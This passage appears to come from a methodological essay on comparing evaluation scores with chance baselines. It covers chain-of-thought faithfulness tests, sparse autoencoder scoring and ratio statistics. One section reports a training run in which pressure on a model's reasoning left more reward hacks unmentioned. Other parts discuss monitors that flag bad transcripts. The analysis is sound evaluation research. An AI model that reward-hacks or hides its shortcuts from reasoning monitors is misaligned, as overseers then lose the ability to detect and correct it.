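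The measured acknowledgement rate also depends on which text is classified. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

Keyword lists can be much looser than Young's. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counts a response as acknowledging the hint if it contains general phrases such as "note that" or "I see that", which are common in ordinary reasoning. Researchers can get a simple null baseline for any such classifier by running it on reasoning from prompts without a hint, where every acknowledgement it finds is a false alarm. They can then correct the measured rate as they would a monitor's flag rate.

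### Cutting or altering the reasoning

An earlier group of tests changes the reasoning itself. In Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the main model had 175 billion parameters and answered questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers altered its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
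- They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether the extra computing time alone helps.
- They had a model reword it, to test whether the phrasing carries hidden information.

Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording hardly changed it. Results from the first two tests varied widely across benchmarks. Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, Lanham and colleagues suspect that the reasoning is post hoc, meaning it was produced after the answer was settled.

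The test that adds mistakes to the reasoning needs a comparison for chance, because the model generates new reasoning after the mistake, and regeneration alone can change the answer. This may explain part of why answers were more sensitive to added mistakes than to cuts on all eight benchmarks. Regenerating the reasoning from the same point without a mistake would measure how much of the difference is due to regeneration.

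Accuracy also limits how many answers reasoning can change. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Two sets of answers that are each 96% correct must match on at least 92% of questions, so reasoning could have changed at most 8% of answers. A low rate of change on these questions is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses its reasoning.

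Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

### The reply about accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that a weak model may give the same answer twice because it always picks the same letter. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning 99.6% of the time, although it was right on only 24% of questions. When the two runs listed the options in different orders, agreement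 fell to 23.0%, about the rate expected from random guessing.

Their main correction is a ratio:

normalised unfaithfulness = same-answer rate / N

N is how often a model answering without reasoning picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in unfaithfulness between models and benchmarks before the correction (R² = 0.025), but most of it afterwards (R² = 0.740). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

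Part of that relationship comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A has an N of 1 and a normalised score of 1. A model that always answers correctly changes its letter when the right answer moves, so with four options it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time. Its N is 0.25 and its score is 4. Dividing by N therefore raises the scores of accurate models more than those of inaccurate ones.

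Bentham and colleagues also report a version that avoids the division and simply gives the model a different order of options with and without reasoning. Accuracy explained even more of the variation in this version (R² = 0.862). That is also partly inevitable, because two sets of mostly correct answers have to match often. A better chance level is the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, calculated as in CAPA from each model's top answers. For ARC-Challenge, this gives:

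| Model | Accuracy with reasoning, options reordered | Same answer, original order | Same answer, options reordered | Expected from accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 26% | 99.6% | 23.0% | 25% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 66.6% | 52.1% | 37% | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% | 70.9% | 62.5% | 46% | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 76.4% | 75.2% | 61% | 0.36 |

After the correction for chance, the Pythia model's apparent unfaithfulness disappears, but the larger Llama models still give the same answer with and without reasoning more often than their accuracy predicts. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the trend with size on this benchmark. The trend could still reflect question difficulty, since a model tends to fail on the same hard questions either way.

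Lanham and colleagues expected measured faithfulness to fall as accuracy rises, because a capable model may already know the answer and not need its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful. Their objection is persuasive because the test measures whether the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer, and reasoning can be unnecessary but still faithful. For example, someone who can do a sum in their head may still write down the steps they actually took.

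### Other evidence on the same cases

Some reasoning that fails the hint test may pass a test of this second kind. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes reasoning that the hint test counts as unfaithful and replaces it with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint. A changed answer can show that the answer depended on the reasoning, provided that answers change less often when the original reasoning is left in place. But a monitor reading the reasoning would still not learn about the hint.

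Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic tests with human judgements from FaithCoT-Bench. In the data they analysed, 69% of the reasoning labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Predicting that reasoning is unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. Only an LLM judge did better, at 0.782.

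That rule needs an answer key, so it is useful as a null baseline but not as a detector. Angdembay and colleagues held accuracy fixed by scoring right and wrong answers separately. Among right answers, the metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge scored 0.830. Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, while the judge scored 0.679.

The same-answer test makes accurate models look less faithful, but human readers found more unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers than behind right ones, possibly because a wrong answer makes them look harder for faults. Whatever the reason, a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the comparison holds accuracy fixed.

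### Hidden shortcuts during training

In October 2026, Google published figures on reasoning that leaves out shortcuts. They concern reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied a shorter account, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run had three results:

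- The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure is a share of all hacks, so it can rise because silent hacks become more common or because open ones become rarer. Suppose training started with 112 silent hacks and 888 open ones. The table shows what the end of training would look like under different assumptions, for the same number of attempts.

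| Assumption | Open hacks | Silent hacks | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hacks fell by 61%, silent hacks stayed the same | 346 | 112 | 24.4% |
| Open hacks fell by 61%, silent share as reported | 346 | 198 | 36.4% |
| All hacks rose by 26%, silent share as reported | 801 | 459 | 36.4% |
| Open hacks fell by 61%, all hacks rose by 26% | 346 | 914 | 72.5% |

In the first row, the silent share more than doubles even though the number of silent hacks does not rise. This increase would account for about half of the reported rise. The second row requires 77% more silent hacks than before, and the third requires about four times as many.

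The last row doesn't match the reported 36.4%, so the 61% and the 26% can't both be changes in the number of hacks. The 61% refers to words, and a model can still disclose a hack in fewer words. The 26% refers to features of solutions, which may not correspond one-to-one with hacks.

Silent hacks probably became more common, but it is unclear by how much without the counts. For their number to have stayed at 112, open hacks would have had to fall by 78%, and total hacks by more than two-thirds, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased. Google also reports a comparable run after it had hidden the model's thoughts, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Comparing the two runs gives better evidence than the silent share does that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less, although each condition seems to rest on a single run.

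## When does dividing by a random baseline mislead?

Dividing a score by a random baseline misleads when readers treat the result as a measure of quality, because it depends heavily on how low the baseline is. This ratio, called lift or the ratio to random, is 1 when the score is no better than chance. A score of 0.8 has a lift of 40 if the baseline is 0.02, but only 8 if the baseline is 0.1.

### How the scoring pipeline affects explanation scores

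In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues asked whether explanation scores are stable enough to compare autoencoders across papers. They aimed to score about 250 features at a time in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time:

- the text in which they looked for activating passages (two collections of general web text called the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
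- the random draw of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest (five draws)
- the model that wrote the descriptions (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of each description (the original and three paraphrases)
- the type of autoencoder (three types)

They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its description.

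The type of autoencoder accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in the eighth. The draw of passages accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and over 60% of the variation in purity scores. The choice of text accounted for 46% to 60% of the variation in detection scores. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect the scoring pipeline rather than the autoencoders.

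These percentages probably understate the effect of autoencoder type. On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three types and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four texts, so type seems to affect average scores about as much as text does. Yet the study attributes 2% of the variation to type and 38% to text. This is probably because researchers can follow the same feature from one text to another but not from one autoencoder to another, so only the figure for text would include changes in individual features' scores.

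The five draws also look less random than intended. Their average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, although independent draws for 239 features should give averages within about 0.05 of each other. On Apertus-8B, which has different features, the five averages were in the same order and had similar values. This may be because each draw took passages at the same ranks for every feature. Whatever the cause, keeping the pipeline fixed when comparing autoencoders is sensible.

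### The same overlap with different lifts

Researchers often pick the highest-scoring features for further study, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the same features reached the top each time. They measured the overlap between two top-k lists as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine features contain 11 different features, so their overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82.

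The chance level comes from two random lists of k features out of N:

1. On average, the lists share k²/N features.
2. Together they then contain 2k − k²/N different features.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a chance overlap of k / (2N − k).

Lift is the observed overlap divided by this chance overlap. The overlap can't exceed 1, so the highest possible lift is (2N − k) / k. The table gives examples with 267 features, the number in the paraphrase test on Pythia-160M, for two lists that share 90% of their features.

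| List length | Features shared by random lists | Overlap | Highest possible lift | Lift | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 25.7 | 21.0 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 0.82 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 0.80 |

The last column uses the general formula for chance correction. It hardly changes with list length, while lift falls by more than four-fifths.

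The first two rows match real results. For purity on Pythia-160M, the overlap under paraphrasing was 0.82 for both the top ten and the top 20, but the lift was 42.87 for the top ten and 21.03 for the top 20. A reader who saw only the lifts could easily conclude, wrongly, that the top ten were twice as stable. The highest lift in the study's results table, 43.76 for the top ten on Apertus-8B (43.87 in the text), corresponds to an overlap of 0.88.

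Van der Ben and colleagues chose lift to make results comparable across different numbers of features. Lift is comparable at chance level, where it is always one, but the lift for perfect agreement grows with the number of features. Two identical top-ten lists have a lift of 30.8 when chosen from 159 features, as in one of their tests, and 52.4 when chosen from 267.

A fixed threshold for lift has the same problem. The study recommends caution if lift is below two. With 267 features, top-50 lists must share about 17 features to reach that threshold, but for top-ten lists, an average of less than one shared feature is enough. Short lists can therefore pass the threshold even when they have almost no features in common.

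### Lifts that rest on a few coincidences

Low lifts for short lists are also hard to interpret. With 267 features, two random top-ten lists have no features in common about two-thirds of the time. One shared feature raises the lift from zero to 2.8. The standard deviation of the number shared is 0.6, which is larger than the average of 0.4.

When the text changed, the top-ten lists for simulation scores on Pythia-160M had an average lift of 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 2.63. Across the six pairs of lists from four texts, that lift corresponds to about two shared features, where chance would produce two or three. The result is consistent with chance, but also with lists that overlap more than twice as much as random ones.

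The lift of 0.68 must be an average that includes Wikipedia and computer code, so it doesn't show how the Pile and C4 compare. No single pair of top-ten lists can have a lift of 0.68, because the lift is zero if the lists share no features and about two or more if they share any. Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless take the figure as evidence that even the Pile and C4 produce unrelated lists, which would be surprising for two collections of web text.

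Longer lists give more precise results. Random top-50 lists share 9.4 features on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so a few chance matches change the result much less.

### Ceilings, errors and arbitrary zeros

Precision has the same kind of ceiling as overlap. Its chance level is the prevalence, so the highest possible lift is 1/prevalence. For the earlier monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the figures are:

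| Prevalence | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 48 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 83 | 1,000 |

As prevalence falls, the monitor's lift rises even though its precision drops. At 50% prevalence, almost all of its flags are correct and its lift is two. At the lower prevalence where its lift reaches 83, most of its flags are false alarms.

A ratio also depends on whether we count successes or failures. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 is right 1.8 times as often as random guessing, which has an accuracy of 0.50, and makes a fifth as many errors. If its accuracy rises to 0.99, it is right 1.1 times as often as before and makes a tenth as many errors. Both ratios are correct, so a paper that reports only one can make the same improvement look small or large.

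Ratios have no fixed meaning on scales with no true zero, such as a language model's logits, which are its raw scores for words. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two words have logits of 6 and 3, their ratio is 2. Adding 10 to both lowers the ratio to about 1.23, while the difference stays at 3.

### When the baseline is close to zero

Correlations have a meaningful zero, but chance correlations are close to it, so a small change in the baseline can change the ratio a lot. In Chen's test, for example, Jev scored 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, a ratio of 25. The ratio would have been 110 if the shuffled score had been 0.003, 14 if it had been 0.023, and −25 if it had been −0.013. The difference between the real and shuffled scores would have stayed between 0.31 and 0.34 in all of these cases.

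The problem is more serious when researchers estimate the baseline from a few random runs. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) explains that if the denominator has normally distributed noise, the ratio has no expected value, because the denominator can land arbitrarily close to zero. Averaging the ratios from many tasks may therefore not help, as one task with a tiny baseline can dominate the average. Averaging the scores and the baselines separately and then dividing is usually safer.

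The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio is Fieller's method, from the 1940s. It keeps every ratio r that is compatible with the data. For independent measurements and a 95% interval, these are the values for which:

|score − r × baseline| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE²(score) + r² × SE²(baseline))

SE stands for standard error. If the two scores come from the same items, the formula also needs their covariance.

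Suppose a method scores 0.30 and the random baseline scores 0.10, both with a standard error of 0.03. The ratio is 3, and Fieller's interval runs from 1.8 to 7.4. If the baseline's standard error is 0.06 instead, Fieller's confidence set includes every ratio above 1.3 and also every ratio below −17, because the baseline could be slightly negative. The interval for the difference is informative in both cases, running from 0.12 to 0.28 in the first and from 0.07 to 0.33 in the second.

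*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains the infinite interval geometrically. On a plot with the baseline on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis, the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the data point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the interval contains the slopes of all lines from the origin that meet the ellipse. When the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical, so the slopes are unbounded.

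Researchers often use the bootstrap instead, resampling the data many times and recalculating the ratio each time. This works when the baseline is well away from zero. Otherwise, standard versions can fail because they always give finite limits. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level implies. Bootstrapping the test statistic behind Fieller's method, rather than the ratio, avoids this problem. Leaving out results with infinite intervals doesn't solve it, because the remaining intervals can also miss the true ratio much more often than their confidence level implies.

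A chance level that researchers can calculate exactly, such as 0.25 for guessing between four options, has none of this uncertainty. But dividing by a small chance level still magnifies noise in the score. In the top-ten test with 267 features, this division multiplies every error in the overlap by 52.

### When the baseline is too poor

Subtracting the baseline and dividing by the remaining distance avoids many of these problems, but it can fail in the opposite way. A common example is loss recovered, a measure of how well an autoencoder preserves a model's behaviour. Loss here means the model's average error when it predicts the next token. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculate:

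loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a metric on which an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. The metric has the same form as circuit faithfulness.

Setting a whole layer's activations to zero usually ruins the model's predictions. Suppose this raises the loss from 2.0 to 12.0. Measured against that baseline, an autoencoder with a loss of 2.2 scores 0.98, and one with a loss of 2.1 scores 0.99. The scores are almost equal, although the first autoencoder adds twice as much loss. If the baseline were instead a crude reconstruction with a loss of 3.0, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.90.

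*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticises the measure for this reason. Its largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The 10% figure may in turn overstate the damage, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in computing power. Reporting the increase in loss itself would help readers interpret both figures.

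Scores can bunch together near the top even when autoencoders differ in important ways. Van der Ben and colleagues' three autoencoders for Apertus-8B scored between 0.998 and 0.99999. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), loss recovered fell from 0.967 to 0.919 across five autoencoders with progressively fewer active features, while a score for feature absorption fell from 0.63 to 0.29. Absorption happens when a general feature, such as one for words starting with S, doesn't fire on some of those words because a more specific feature fires instead. Both scores fell, but a reader could easily dismiss the five-point drop in loss recovered.

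A better baseline would spread the scores out, but loss recovered would still be an incomplete measure of quality. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 autoencoders and found that one type, Matryoshka, did slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but clearly better at separating concepts. They also point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time and reveal nothing about the model.

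### Five ways to compare a score with chance

The table applies five measures, including ratios and normalised gains, to two invented methods, each with 100 random runs. Method A scores 0.70, and its random runs average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Method B scores 0.98, and its random runs average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The maximum score is 1 for both.

| Measure | What it answers | Where it fails | A | B |
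|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference: score − random | How many points better than random is it? | Ignores how much room there was to improve | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Ratio: score / random | How many times the random score is it? | Baselines near zero, different ceilings, scales without a true zero | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Normalised gain: (score − random) / (maximum − random) | How much of the available improvement did it achieve? | Baselines close to the maximum, or so poor that every score is near 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
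| Z-score: (score − random) / standard deviation of random runs | How unusual would the score be for a random run? | Huge values for tiny differences when random runs barely vary | 5 | 5 |
| Percentile: share of random runs it beats | How often does it beat a random run? | Can't separate methods that beat every run | 100% | 100% |

A scores higher on the difference and the ratio, B scores higher on the normalised gain, and they tie on the other two. If each point is an extra correct answer, A has gained ten times as many as B. But B has removed a third of the errors that random runs make, compared with a quarter for A.

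Z-scores can also grow simply because a test is longer. A model that gets 55% of yes-or-no questions right is one standard deviation above guessing on 100 questions and ten above it on 10,000. Percentiles stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking logarithms, but with few random runs they are too coarse to show strong evidence.

### When random choices nearly reach the maximum

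Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues (2027) show in *Worse than Random* why a single measure is not enough. They studied feature selection, which here means choosing which columns of a dataset (such as pixels or gene measurements) to keep. On 23 datasets, they compared each of eight methods that don't use the correct labels with 100 random selections of the same size. They scored each selection by training classifiers or grouping the data using only the selected columns.

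No column selection method was significantly better than random selection across the datasets. Individual results were more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%. Without a random baseline, researchers could miss that a new method beats other methods but is worse than picking columns at random.

On four image datasets, classifiers that used randomly selected pixels scored close to the maximum, with almost no variation between runs. Almost any set of pixels contains enough information for these tasks, so a good method has little room to do better. Suppose random selections average 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Dividing a perfect score of 1 by that average gives only 1.01, while a method that scores 0.98 has a z-score of −10, even though it gets just one more item in 100 wrong than random selections do.

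The large negative z-scores on image data still point to a real weakness in some methods. A method that keeps the columns with the most variation did worse than random on all seven image datasets when classifiers did the scoring. Rajabinasab and colleagues suggest that some methods choose many neighbouring pixels with nearly the same information, while a random selection covers the whole image. The z-score shows that the disadvantage is unlikely to be luck, but readers need the difference in scores to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

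By contrast, random selections did badly on madelon, an artificial dataset with a few useful columns hidden among many useless ones, and two of the methods clearly beat them. A dataset like this is a better test of whether a method can find useful columns than the easy image datasets, where we can learn little about a method from a tie.

The number of random runs also matters. When researchers kept at most 10% of the columns, the best and worst random runs on the same dataset differed by up to about 0.2, so a method could look good or bad depending on which single run it was compared with. Rajabinasab and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of many runs.

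### When a ratio is the right measure

A ratio is useful when we want to know how many times larger one score is than another and both have the same base rate. Suppose two monitors check the same traffic, where 0.1% of transcripts are bad, and have precisions of 0.08 and 0.04. Reviewers who spend the same time on each flag will find twice as many bad transcripts per hour with the first monitor. Dividing both precisions by the base rate of 0.001 gives lifts of 80 and 40, so the first is still twice the second.

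Ratios also work well for comparing risks. If one monitor misses 10% of bad transcripts and another misses 1%, the first lets through ten times as many from the same traffic. This holds whether there are 100 bad transcripts or 10,000, but a team needs to know how many there are to decide whether the better monitor is worth its cost.

A large ratio can go with a small risk. For the pairs of checkers described earlier, correlated errors raised the share of false claims that both accept about 31-fold when each accepts 1%, but only about twofold when each accepts 20%. The second pair still lets through 28 times as many false claims as the first.

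Any ratio to random should come with the original score, the baseline and the highest ratio possible on that test. If the baseline is an estimate, readers also need to know how many random runs it is based on and how much they varied. Where the baseline could plausibly be zero, the difference between the score and the baseline, with its confidence interval, is a better main result. For the paraphrase test on Pythia-160M, reporting that top-ten lists shared about nine features, compared with 0.4 for random lists, is clearer than reporting a lift of 42.87.
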